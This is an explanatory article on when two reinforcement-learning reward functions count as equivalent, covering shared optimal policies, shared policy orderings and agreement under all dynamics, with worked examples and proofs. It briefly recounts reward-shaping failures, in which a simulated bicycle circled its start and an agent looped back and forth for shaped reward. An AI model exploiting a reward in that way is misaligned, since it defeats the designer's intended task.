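# Three notions of reward equivalence: same optimal policies, same policy ordering, same behaviour under all dynamics

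## What are a reward, a policy ordering and the three kinds of equivalence?

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, a designer specifies a task with a reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Several reward functions can specify the same task. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither do some less obvious changes.

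The literature has at least three definitions of equivalence between reward functions, which differ in what the two rewards must agree about. Under the weakest, two rewards are equivalent if the same behaviour is optimal under both in one particular environment. A stricter definition requires both to give the same ranking of all behaviour in that environment, from best to worst. The third requires the rewards to agree even when the way the environment works changes.

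### Environments, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The environment is everything in the MDP except the reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) writes it as an MDP with a gap where the reward would be, and every question about equivalence compares the results of putting different rewards in that gap.

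The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. These probabilities are the environment's transition dynamics, and "Markov" means that they do not depend on how the agent reached the present state. The reward function R(s,a,s′) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ.

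A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It can be deterministic, with all the probability on one action, or it can randomise. Following a policy produces a trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and onwards, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted total:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ·R(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²·R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

This sum is always finite when γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states. The environment, the policy or both are usually random, so one policy can lead to many trajectories. The policy value J(π) is the expected return when the agent follows π from the starting distribution.

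### A three-state example

An example environment has three states, Start, Middle and End, and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent always begins in Start. End is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | End | 1 | 2 |
| Start | via | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Start | slip | End | 1/2 | 0 |
| Start | slip | Middle | 1/2 | −1 |
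| Middle | any | End | 1 | 6 |
| End | any | End | 1 | 0 |

We call the reward in the last column the base reward. It is 0 for every transition missing from the table, such as going from Start to Middle by "direct". Those transitions cannot happen here, but the reward function still assigns them a value.

The values come out most easily by working backwards. The value of an action is the expected sum of its immediate reward and γ times the value of the state it leads to. End pays nothing for ever, so its value is 0. Middle pays 6 on the way to End, so its value is 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. From Start:

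- via earns 0 now and reaches Middle: 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.
- direct earns 2 now and reaches End: 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.
- slip reaches End half the time, for a return of 0, and Middle half the time, for a return of −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The average is 1.

So via is best, direct second and slip last. This ordering depends on both the reward and the environment. If γ were 0.2 and everything else stayed the same, via would be worth only 1.2, and direct would be best.

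An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher value, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal if, in every state, it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. In the example, such a policy always chooses the action *via* in Start. In Middle and End all actions are equally good, so the policy can choose among them with any probabilities, which means there are infinitely many optimal policies.

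This is slightly stricter than requiring a policy to maximise J. Suppose direct gave a reward of 10 and Middle had a second, worse exit. A policy that takes direct never reaches Middle, so it maximises J whatever it would do there, but under the strict definition it is optimal only if it would also choose the better exit in Middle. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the looser wording, but its proof about optimal policies works with the optimal actions in each state, so the difference seems to matter little. From here on, "optimal" has the strict sense.

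The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J, ties included. It contains a good deal more than the ranking of the three actions, because it covers policies that randomise. No policy ever returns to Start, so the value of a policy in the example is a plain weighted average:

J(π) = 2 × P(direct) + 3 × P(via) + 1 × P(slip)

A policy that tosses a fair coin between via and slip has J = 2, the same as direct. If the reward for direct rises from 2 to 2.5, the three actions keep the order via, direct, slip, but direct now ranks above the coin toss, so the policy ordering has changed. Ties and near-ties with randomised policies therefore determine how far apart the actions are, as well as their order.

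### Three ways for two rewards to agree

The formal study of the question starts with *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which investigates which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy. The paper is concerned with reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide a learner, which can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards its goal and lost nothing for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The slides also give a numerical example in which each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then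 earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. Without discounting, an agent that does this forever collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

A modified reward should at least preserve the best behaviour. Two rewards are same-optimum equivalent if they have exactly the same set of optimal policies when the whole environment (states, actions, transition dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor) is held fixed. Overlap between the sets is not enough. A reward that is 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including all those that are optimal under the base reward, but it is not equivalent to the base reward, because an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer via.

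Same-ordering equivalence compares how two rewards order all policies in the same fixed environment. The rewards are equivalent if, for any two policies π and π′, the first gives J(π) ≥ J(π′) exactly when the second does. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding a globally optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of the policies these algorithms could produce. They characterised the rewards that share a set of optimal policies and left those that share a policy ordering to future work.

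Skalse and Abate took that up in the 2023 paper, which defines both relations and names them OPT (same optimal policies) and ORD (same ordering of policies). They credited the characterisation of OPT to the earlier work and presented the characterisation of ORD as new. The 2024 article restates the two relations with the transition function and the discount factor as subscripts, which shows that both relations are defined for a particular choice of the two.

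Rewards with the same ordering always have the same optimal policies. Proving this takes more than comparing the top-ranked policies, because those can include policies that act badly in states they never visit, which the strict definition of "optimal" rules out. Skalse and Abate also show that if every state is reachable, two rewards that share an ordering for one starting distribution share it for all of them. This includes distributions that give every state some chance of coming first, under which only a policy that acts optimally everywhere can maximise J. Rewards with the same optimal policies can still have different orderings. For example, raising direct to 2.5 in the base reward leaves via as the only optimal choice in Start, so the two rewards are same-optimum equivalent, but the coin toss has already shown that their orderings differ.

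All-dynamics equivalence requires two rewards to agree under every possible choice of transition probabilities, with the states, the actions and, for the moment, the discount factor held fixed. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, call rewards equivalent "in a strong sense" when they induce identical optimal policies under any transition dynamics. The idea already appears in the 1999 paper, where Ng and colleagues showed that two kinds of change are always safe, a positive linear transformation and the addition of a difference in potential between states (potential shaping). They also showed that any other change may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. More changes may therefore be safe in a single environment whose transition probabilities are known.

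The formal definition in Jenner and colleagues differs a little from their informal one because it concerns an added term F rather than a pair of rewards. F is "optimality-preserving" if, for every reward R and every MDP compatible with a given set of allowed transitions, R + F has the same optimal policies as R. This is stricter than requiring two particular rewards to have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. For example, a reward and its double have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, but their difference is the original reward, which changes the optimal policies when added to the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues use the similar term "optimality-preserving transformation" for a far more permissive condition, which requires only that the set of optimal actions in each state stays the same in one environment with fixed dynamics.

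A definition of "agreement under all dynamics" must also specify what the rewards agree on. This can be the optimal policies (as in both definitions above), the policy ordering, or preferences between lotteries over trajectories. A lottery is any probability distribution over trajectories, even one that no policy can produce, and lotteries are ranked by expected return. In the example, the trajectory in which the agent slips and lands in Middle has a return of 2, the same as direct. A person could therefore be indifferent between "slip and land in Middle, for certain" and "direct", though no policy can guarantee the first, because an agent that slips lands in Middle only half the time.

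Jenner and colleagues fix the discount factor γ along with the set of allowed transitions, so agreement in their sense means agreement under all dynamics at one value of γ. Agreement under all dynamics and all discount factors is a stronger condition.

Each of these relations groups together all the rewards that yield the same object, where the object is something computed from a reward, such as its set of optimal policies or its policy ordering. Skalse and colleagues call this grouping an invariance partition. For an all-dynamics notion, the object is a catalogue with one entry for each possible choice of dynamics. If one object can be computed from another, then rewards that agree on the second must agree on the first. Rewards with the same catalogue of policy orderings therefore have the same ordering in any single environment, but the converse need not hold.

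### Why the reward depends on the next state

Many treatments of reinforcement learning use a simpler reward function, either R(s,a), which depends on the state and action, or R(s), which depends only on the state. The slip action shows that this choice matters when comparing rewards.

No reward that depends only on the present state can reproduce the ordering 3, 2, 1 in this environment. With such a reward, all three actions in Start would give the same immediate reward, so their values could differ only because of where they lead. Direct leads to End, via leads to Middle, and slip leads to either with equal chances, so the value of slip would be halfway between the other two. Under the base reward, it is below both.

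A reward on states and actions can do this if we replace the two outcomes of slip, 0 and −1, with their average, −1/2, whichever state the agent lands in. Slip is then worth −0.5 + 0.5 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 6) = 1, as before. Skalse and Abate observe that averaging R(s,a,s′) over the next states always gives a reward on states and actions with the same J for every policy and the same optimal action values. The third argument, s′, is therefore unnecessary for preserving these values when the transition probabilities are fixed.

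However, the average uses the transition probabilities, so the two rewards match only while those probabilities stay the same. Suppose the dynamics change so that slip always lands in Middle. Slip is then worth −1 + 3 = 2 under the base reward, the same as direct. Under the averaged reward it is worth −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, which is more than direct. If via also leads to End and earns nothing, the optimal policies differ too, because direct and slip are both optimal under the base reward but only slip is optimal under the averaged one. The two rewards therefore agree on every policy in the original environment but not under all dynamics. Lotteries also distinguish them, even without a change of dynamics, because the trajectory that slips into Middle returns 2 under one reward and 2.5 under the other. Skalse and Abate keep the next state in the reward because some of their results cover several transition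 functions.

Successor redistribution moves reward between next states while preserving its expected value. It is impossible for rewards defined only on states and actions, because these don't depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the domain can therefore only reduce the number of rewards that cannot be told apart. Some potential shaping is still possible under this restriction, and how much depends on the environment.

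Extra states can carry the missing information, so one could argue that the choice of domain is a formality. In the example, one would split Middle in two, according to whether the agent arrived by via or by slip, and give a reward of 4 instead of 6 for leaving the second copy. The penalty of 1 becomes a penalty of 2 because it falls one step later, at half weight, and slipping into Middle is again worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Skalse and colleagues accept this for a designer who is modelling a task. They are more cautious when someone is inferring a reward from data, and I think the numbers above justify that caution. The observer may have no data about the auxiliary states, and then using a reward on states and actions amounts to assuming that the true reward ignores which state each step leads to.

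The reward itself could also be random. For example, direct could give 0 or 4 with equal probability instead of always giving 2. Policy values are expectations, so only the mean of 2 enters J, and the two versions are equivalent under all three notions. The spread would matter to a risk-sensitive agent, a case Skalse and colleagues leave to future work.

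## When do two rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment?

In the example, the reward for direct can take any value below 3 without changing the optimal policies, because via is worth 3 and remains the only optimal action in Start. At 3 the two actions tie, and above 3 only direct is optimal. Most changes are harder to judge by eye, because changing the reward in one state also changes the value of every action that leads there. Skalse and colleagues found a condition that covers all changes.

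### The exact condition

Take an environment with fixed transition dynamics and a fixed discount factor γ, and two rewards R₁ and R₂. They have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function ψ, giving one number for each state, such that for every state s and action a

E[R₂(s,a,S′) + γ·ψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S′. Skalse and colleagues call a change from R₁ to R₂ that meets this condition an optimality-preserving transformation. Skalse and Abate restate the theorem in their 2024 article as the characterisation of same-optimum equivalence.

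The left-hand side is the value of taking action a under R₂, provided that ψ gives the correct value of the state the agent reaches. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so at least one action reaches equality and none exceeds it. ψ(s) is therefore the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function of R₂, which gives the value of each state when the agent acts optimally. So ψ does give the correct values, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal actions under R₂. By assumption, they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the condition.

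When R₂ is given, there is only one candidate for ψ, and testing for equivalence means solving R₂ and comparing the optimal actions. When R₂ is not given, one can start from ψ instead. Skalse and Abate (2023) describe this as picking any new value function, then adjusting the reward to respect it while keeping the same actions optimal. The expected reward of an optimal action must be ψ(s) − γ·E[ψ(S′)], and that of any other action can be any number below this.

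This freedom is considerable. For example, let ψ be 1 for Start, −20 for Middle and 0 for End. The reward for via must then be 1 − 0.5 × (−20) = 11, and the reward for leaving Middle must be −20. The reward for direct can be anything below 1, and the average reward for slip can be anything below 6. Every optimal policy still goes through Middle, even though it was the best state to be in under the base reward and is now by far the worst.

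The gap of an action is how far its value falls short of the best value in the same state. Under the base reward, the gaps in Start are 0 for via, 1 for direct and 2 for slip. Two rewards are same-optimum equivalent when exactly the same actions have a gap of zero under both. Potential shaping and successor redistribution leave every gap unchanged, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies every gap by that constant, so all three preserve the optimal policies. An optimality-preserving transformation can also change each positive gap to any other positive number, independently of the others.

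An extreme case sets ψ to 0 everywhere and every positive gap to 1, which gives a reward of 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others. Every reward has an equivalent of this form, and an agent that considered only the immediate reward would act optimally under it. But constructing this equivalent requires solving the original problem first, and it doesn't preserve how much better one action is than another.

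The optimal policies can change even when the individual rewards stay in the same order and every zero stays zero. Suppose leaving Middle gives a reward of 3 instead of 6. The rewards in the example change from −1, 0, 2 and 6 to −1, 0, 2 and 3, but via is now worth only 1.5, so direct is optimal. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change to the rewards a zero-preserving monotonic transformation. In some environments, even a complete and error-free ranking of short stretches of behaviour by their return cannot rule out such changes, so it may not determine the optimal policies.

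### Lowering the reward for direct

If we lower the reward for direct from 2 to 0.5 and change nothing else, the three states still have values 3, 6 and 0. We use these values for ψ.

| State | Action | Expected reward + 0.5 × expected ψ of next state | ψ of this state | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | via | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | yes |
| Start | direct | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 3 | no |
| Start | slip | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 | 3 | no |
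| Middle | any | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 | yes |
| End | any | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | yes |

Equality holds for the optimal actions under the base reward, which are the action "via" and every action in Middle and End. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies in this environment.

Via is still the best policy, but slip is now worth more than direct. This makes no difference to an agent that takes via. But if the learning algorithm never discovers via, or something blocks it, an agent trained on the base reward would choose direct, while one trained on the lowered reward would choose slip. Under the base reward, direct is worth 2 and slip is worth 1, so training on the lowered reward loses 1, which is half the range of policy values (1 to 3).

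If something blocks via, the environment has changed and the theorem no longer applies. An algorithm that merely fails to find via loses just as much, even though it is still in the original environment, where the two rewards are equivalent. This can happen because the equivalence covers only optimal policies, and the algorithm's policy isn't optimal.

A policy that is nearly optimal under one of two equivalent rewards can also be bad under the other. If we set direct back to 2 and add 1.99 to the reward for slip, whichever state the agent lands in, slip is worth 2.99. That is still less than via, so the new reward is also equivalent to the base reward. But training on the new reward that stops within 0.01 of the best achievable value could produce an agent that always chooses slip, which is the worst policy under the base reward.

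Some changes of no practical importance break the equivalence. All actions in Middle earn 6. If one of them earned 6.001, only that one would be optimal there, and the set of optimal policies would shrink. Yet no policy's value from Start would change by more than 0.0005. Same-optimum equivalence depends on which actions tie for best, but not on the size of any gap that stays positive.

Changing the runner-up's value can improve the results of an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent, a common model of noisy decision-making, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where the value is computed as if all later choices were optimal. With β = 1, such an agent takes via 67% of the time under the base reward, direct 24% and slip 9%. Under the reward that lowers direct to 0.5, it takes them 82%, 7% and 11% of the time. Measured by the base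 reward, the first agent averages about 2.58 and the second about 2.71, because the second chooses direct by mistake less often. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, for a given β, only if they differ by potential shaping and successor redistribution, which amounts to having identical gaps.

### One shared policy, the whole set, or only the visited states

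"Have the same optimal policy" sometimes means only that some policy is optimal under both rewards, so their sets of optimal policies overlap but need not be equal. Overlap is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. The zero reward shares an optimal policy with the base reward (always take via) and another with the negative of the base reward (always take slip), but the base reward and its negative have no optimal policy in common. Skalse and colleagues give this lack of transitivity as a reason their framework of reward transformations does not suit the case where an observed policy may leave out some optimal actions.

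A single optimal policy can carry as much information as the whole set if it gives positive probability to every optimal action, because any action it never takes must then be suboptimal. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy "maximally supportive", and their theorem covers both this case and the set of all optimal policies. The theorem also requires the policy to depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise someone could encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of choosing one action over another in Middle, where all actions are equally good.

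Skalse and Abate (2023) confirm that it is necessary to show every optimal action. Among rules that take a reward and return some or all of the optimal actions in each state, only the rule that always returns all of them is guaranteed to identify the full set of optimal policies.

An observer who wrongly assumes that a policy is maximally supportive can infer a reward that is not equivalent to the true one. Suppose the true reward for direct is 3, so that it ties with via, and the observed agent always takes via. The observer concludes that direct is worse and infers a reward under which only via is optimal. An agent trained to optimality on this reward still behaves optimally under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues observe that the mistake is mild for training an agent, because no suboptimal action becomes optimal.

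Someone who will train on R₂ but cares about R₁ can use a weaker requirement. If training reaches an optimal policy, it is enough that every policy optimal under R₂ is also optimal under R₁. This holds when at least one action in each state reaches equality in the condition, and every action that does so is optimal under R₁. The reward that gives 6.001 for one action in Middle meets this requirement as a substitute for the base reward, but the zero reward does not. The base reward is not a safe substitute for the 6.001 version, because training on it could produce a policy that is slightly suboptimal under that version.

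A further weakening is to require agreement only in the states that an optimal agent visits. This makes no difference in the original example, because an agent that takes via passes through all three states. It does in the earlier variant, where direct has reward 10 and Middle has a second, worse exit. If the good exit has reward 6 and the reward for the second exit rises from 1 to 8, the second exit becomes the better one. But via then has a value of only 4, so an optimal agent in Start still takes direct. An observer would see the same trajectories under both rewards, but the two rewards are not same-optimum equivalent because they have different optimal actions in Middle.

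Skalse and colleagues also characterise this looser relation for an agent that takes every optimal action with positive probability. The condition with ψ still applies, but the actions that reach equality need to match the optimal actions of R₁ only in the states that this agent visits.

The reward in unvisited states is still restricted. If an exit from Middle gave a reward of 100, via would be worth 50 and the agent would go to Middle. To keep the agent away, the reward for taking via would have to drop below −40, and the average reward for slip below −15. Skalse and colleagues say that the reward for leaving the visited states must "compensate" for the value of what lies beyond. The reward is free of this restriction only in states that no policy can reach.

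The states an agent visits also depend on where it starts. If the agent started in Middle, the two rewards in the modified example would immediately produce different behaviour. Same-optimum equivalence doesn't have this weakness, because its condition doesn't include the starting distribution. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that changing this distribution doesn't affect the relation.

This depends on the strict definition of "optimal". If "optimal" meant only "maximises J", two rewards would have the same optimal policies whenever they agreed in the visited states, and the theorem about visited states would fully describe the relation.

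### When the optimal policies determine the full ranking

The base reward and the version with direct at 0.5 have the same optimal policies but rank direct and slip in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for any transition dynamics and discount factor, there are two rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings, unless the environment has exactly one state and two actions. Their 2023 paper omitted this exception and stated that optimal policies never suffice to identify the ordering. Both papers assume that every state is reachable, and the result presumably also assumes at least two actions, since with one action there is only one policy.

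In the exceptional case of one state and two actions, a policy is determined by the probability p of taking the first action, and J is a straight-line function of p. J rises with p if the first action is better, falls if the second is better, and stays flat if they tie. The set of optimal actions determines which of these holds, and therefore the whole policy ordering.

In larger environments, the optimal policies of some rewards still determine the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate give the example of one state with three actions, two of which are optimal. A policy's value then depends only on how often it takes the third action, and taking it less often is always better. The ordering is also determined if all actions are optimal in all states, because every policy then has the same value. Skalse and Abate call these cases marginal.

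The gaps account for all of these exceptions. A policy's shortfall from the best possible J is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. If only one action in one state has a positive gap, policies rank by how often they take that action, with later occasions discounted, and the size of the gap doesn't affect the ordering. With two or more positive gaps, the ordering also depends on their relative sizes, which can't be inferred from the optimal policies.

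The base reward has two positive gaps, 1 for direct and 2 for slip. An environment with 100 states, four actions per state and only one optimal action in each state would have 300 positive gaps.

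## When do two rewards rank every policy the same way in one environment?

Two rewards have the same policy ordering only if the gaps have the same relative sizes under both. For example, under every reward with the same ordering as the base reward, the gap for slip is twice the gap for direct.

Skalse and Abate proved the exact condition in their 2023 paper and restated it in their 2024 article. If every state in the environment is reachable, two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

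- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ that gives a number to each state;
- successor redistribution, which keeps the expected reward for each state and action;
- positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant.

The order of the changes doesn't matter, so any series of them reduces to one of each. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor, successor redistribution depends on the transition dynamics, and scaling depends on neither.

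### Why these changes keep the ranking

Potential shaping adds γΦ to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts Φ when it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by an extra factor of γ and the two terms cancel. Only the subtraction for leaving the first state, s₀, remains. The return of every trajectory therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and the value of every policy falls by the expected value of Φ(s₀), which is the same for all policies.

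Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so the theorem doesn't list it separately. In the example, adding 1 to every reward raises J by 2 for every policy.

Successor redistribution does not change J. The base reward for slip is 0 on reaching End and −1 on reaching Middle. If we change these to 9 and −10, the average is still −0.5, so slip is still worth −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and every policy keeps its value. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, because they don't affect any average.

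This change greatly alters the returns of individual trajectories, but no policy can choose between slipping into End and slipping into Middle. The return for slipping into End rises from 0 to 9, the highest of any trajectory in the environment. The return for slipping into Middle falls from 2 to −7.

The change does affect an algorithm that must estimate values from experience. The standard deviation of slip's return rises from 1 to 8, so estimating its average to the same precision takes 64 times as many attempts. An algorithm that tried each action once would have an even chance of getting a return of 9 from slip and ranking it first. Two rewards can therefore order policies the same way and still differ in how easily an algorithm learns from them.

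Combining the three changes can make a reward unrecognisable. Take the version with 9 and −10, double it, and shape the result with a potential of 6 for Start, 20 for Middle and 0 for End:

| Transition | Base reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, direct, End | 2 | −2 |
| Start, via, Middle | 0 | 4 |
| Start, slip, End | 0 | 12 |
| Start, slip, Middle | −1 | −16 |
| Middle, any action, End | 6 | −8 |
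| End, any action, End | 0 | 0 |

Leaving Middle now gives a reward of −8 instead of 6. The policy values become 4 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0 for via, −2 for direct and −4 for slip. These are the old values of 3, 2 and 1, doubled and then reduced by 6, so every policy keeps its rank.

Two rewards have the same ordering exactly when multiplying all the gaps of the first by one positive constant gives the gaps of the second. This follows from the theorem because potential shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential, turns the expected reward of each action into minus its gap. Every reward therefore has the same ordering as one that gives the agent minus the gap of each action it takes. In the table, the gaps in Start double from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4, and all actions in Middle and End remain tied.

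This also explains a result about inferring rewards from a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often, with β setting how strongly it favours them. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes the wrong β still infers a reward with the right policy ordering, as long as the rest of the model is correct. If β is really 2 and the observer assumes 1, all the inferred gaps are twice their true size, but their ratios are unchanged.

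### Separating behaviour from reward

It remains to show that no other change preserves the ordering. The proof uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which lists, for each transition, the discounted expected number of times the policy makes it. A transition on the first step counts as 1, on the second as γ, on the third as γ², and so on. The example has the following counts:

| Transition | Always direct | Always via | Always slip |
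|---|---|---|---|
| Start, direct, End | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, via, Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start, slip, End | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Start, slip, Middle | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Middle, any action, End | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| End, any action, End | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To get J, multiply each count by the reward for that transition and add the results. For slip this gives ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 0 = 1, as before. If we write the reward and the occupancy measure η as vectors with one entry per transition, J is their inner product:

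J(π) = η(π) · R

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. For a given occupancy measure, J is a linear function of the reward.

There are 3 states, 3 actions and 3 possible next states, so each vector has 27 entries. Most vectors with 27 entries are not the occupancy measure of any policy, because the entries of an occupancy measure have to satisfy two kinds of equation.

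The transition dynamics fix how the count for a state and action divides among the next states. Slip's count, for example, must divide equally between End and Middle. There are 9 state-action pairs with three next states each, which gives 27 counts, but only the 9 totals for the pairs are free.

The counts must also satisfy one balance equation per state. The discounted number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of arrivals there. For example, if the agent always takes via, it arrives in Middle once, on the first step, so the count for leaving Middle is 0.5. These equations remove 3 more dimensions, leaving 6. In general, the number of dimensions falls from |S||A||S| to |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

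Any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. In each state, that policy takes each action with probability equal to the action's share of the state's total count. Because the equations are linear, any weighted average of two non-negative solutions is also a non-negative solution, so the set of occupancy measures is convex.

Averaging occupancy measures can give a different policy from averaging action probabilities. Suppose one policy takes via and then the first action in Middle, while another takes direct but would take the second action if it reached Middle. The average of their occupancy measures belongs to a policy that chooses via and direct with equal probability in Start but always takes the first action in Middle, because only the policy that takes via reaches Middle.

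### The part of a reward that affects the ranking

All the occupancy measures in the example lie in a flat, six-dimensional space inside the 27-dimensional one. We can split any reward vector into a part parallel to this flat space and a part perpendicular to it. The occupancy measures don't differ in the perpendicular direction, so the perpendicular part adds the same amount to J for every policy and only the parallel part affects the ranking.

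A reward with no parallel part is trivial, meaning all policies have the same value under it in the given environment. The zero reward is trivial, and so is a reward of 1 when slip lands in End, −1 when it lands in Middle and 0 otherwise. Trivial rewards fill the remaining 27 − 6 = 21 dimensions. Skalse and Abate calculate that successor redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions (18 here) and potential shaping for |S| (3 here). The two overlap only in the zero reward, so together they account for all 21. Every trivial reward can therefore be obtained from the zero reward by potential shaping and successor redistribution.

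The numbers match because each equation that restricts the counts allows a change in the reward that doesn't affect how policies rank. Slip's two outcomes always have equal counts, so reward can be moved from one outcome to the other. Visits to a state balance with arrivals there, so reward added on arrival can be offset by reward subtracted on departure.

Now take two non-trivial rewards R₁ and R₂ whose parallel parts point in different directions. Scale both parallel parts to length 1, call them u₁ and u₂, and let v = u₁ − u₂. If an occupancy measure moves a small distance along v, J₁ changes in proportion to

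u₁ · v = 1 − u₁ · u₂,

which is positive, because the inner product of two different vectors of length 1 is less than 1. J₂ changes in proportion to

u₂ · v = u₁ · u₂ − 1,

which is negative.

Such a move is always possible from a policy that takes every action with positive probability. If every state is reachable, every possible transition has a positive count under this policy, and the counts stay positive after a small enough move. The new counts therefore belong to another policy, which is better than the original under R₁ and worse under R₂, so the two rewards order the policies differently.

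So if two non-trivial rewards R₁ and R₂ share an ordering, the parallel part of R₂ must be a positive number a times the parallel part of R₁. The difference R₂ − aR₁ then has no parallel part, so it is trivial. We can therefore get R₂ from R₁ by multiplying by a and applying potential shaping and successor redistribution, which are the three changes in the theorem. A trivial reward makes every policy tie, so it shares its ordering only with other trivial rewards, and the theorem holds for these pairs too.

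Skalse and Abate use the same decomposition of J but find the dimension of the set of occupancy measures differently. They get an upper bound by counting the changes in reward that leave J unchanged, then use invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, to show that the occupancy measures fill a region with that many dimensions.

A policy ordering contains much more information than a set of optimal policies. Each direction in the six-dimensional space gives a different non-trivial ordering, so there are infinitely many. Same-optimum equivalence sorts all possible rewards into only 343 classes, because each of the three states has 7 possible non-empty sets of optimal actions, and 7 × 7 × 7 = 343.

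### From a ranking to a scale

If the parallel parts differ only by the factor a, every difference in value between two policies under R₂ is a times the difference under R₁. This means that

J₂(π) = a·J₁(π) + b

for all policies, with a positive and b any constant. Two rewards that merely rank policies the same way must therefore also agree on how far apart the policies are, up to the choice of unit and zero point.

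This follows from ties with randomised policies. If we average the occupancy measures of a best and a worst policy under R₁, with weight p on the best, we get the occupancy measure of a randomised policy. As p goes from 0 to 1, this mixture's J₁ rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest, so any policy π ties with the mixture for some p. If R₂ has the same ordering, π ties with the same mixture under R₂. The mixture's J₂ is also a weighted average, with the same p, of the J₂ values of the best and worst policies. J₂(π) therefore lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best as J₁(π) does.

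The published proofs justify this step in one sentence: J is linear in the occupancy measure, so every monotonic transformation of it is affine (it multiplies J by a constant and adds another). The conclusion is right, but it also requires the set of occupancy measures to be convex. If we compare only a few deterministic policies, J is still linear, but two rewards can rank those policies the same way without satisfying J₂ = aJ₁ + b.

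Lowering the reward for direct from 2 to 1.5 keeps the deterministic policies in the same order, but direct now ranks below the even mixture of via and slip instead of tying with it.

The formula gives the same answer. Via and slip are still worth 3 and 1, so a must be 1 and b must be 0, and direct would have to be worth 2. With the rest of the base reward fixed, any reward for direct between 1 and 3 keeps the deterministic policies in the same order, but only a reward of exactly 2 preserves the ordering of all policies.

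Some comparisons depend on the unit and zero point, so they can differ between equivalent rewards. Via is worth three times as much as slip under the base reward, but under the changed reward in this section's first table, via is worth 0 and slip is worth −4. Direct is halfway between them under both rewards. Skalse and Abate also use this relation to define distances between rewards that are zero exactly when the two rewards share an ordering.

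### What happens with unreachable states

The theorem requires every state to be reachable by at least one policy. The example meets this condition because an agent that takes via passes through all three states.

Suppose instead that the agent always begins in Middle and so can never reach Start. Every policy then has J = 6, so the base reward is trivial. Raising the reward for direct to 100 leaves J at 6 for every policy, so the two rewards have the same ordering. But the three changes can't turn one reward into the other, because they preserve the ratios of all gaps, including those in Start, and the new reward makes direct the optimal action there. The three changes still preserve the ordering, but they no longer produce every reward that has it.

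Skalse and Abate describe the assumption as mainly a theoretical convenience, because one can delete unreachable states from the model. This works as long as the starting distribution stays the same. If the agent later begins in Start, the deleted state has to go back into the model, and the two rewards order policies differently.

### When raising one reward lowers the other

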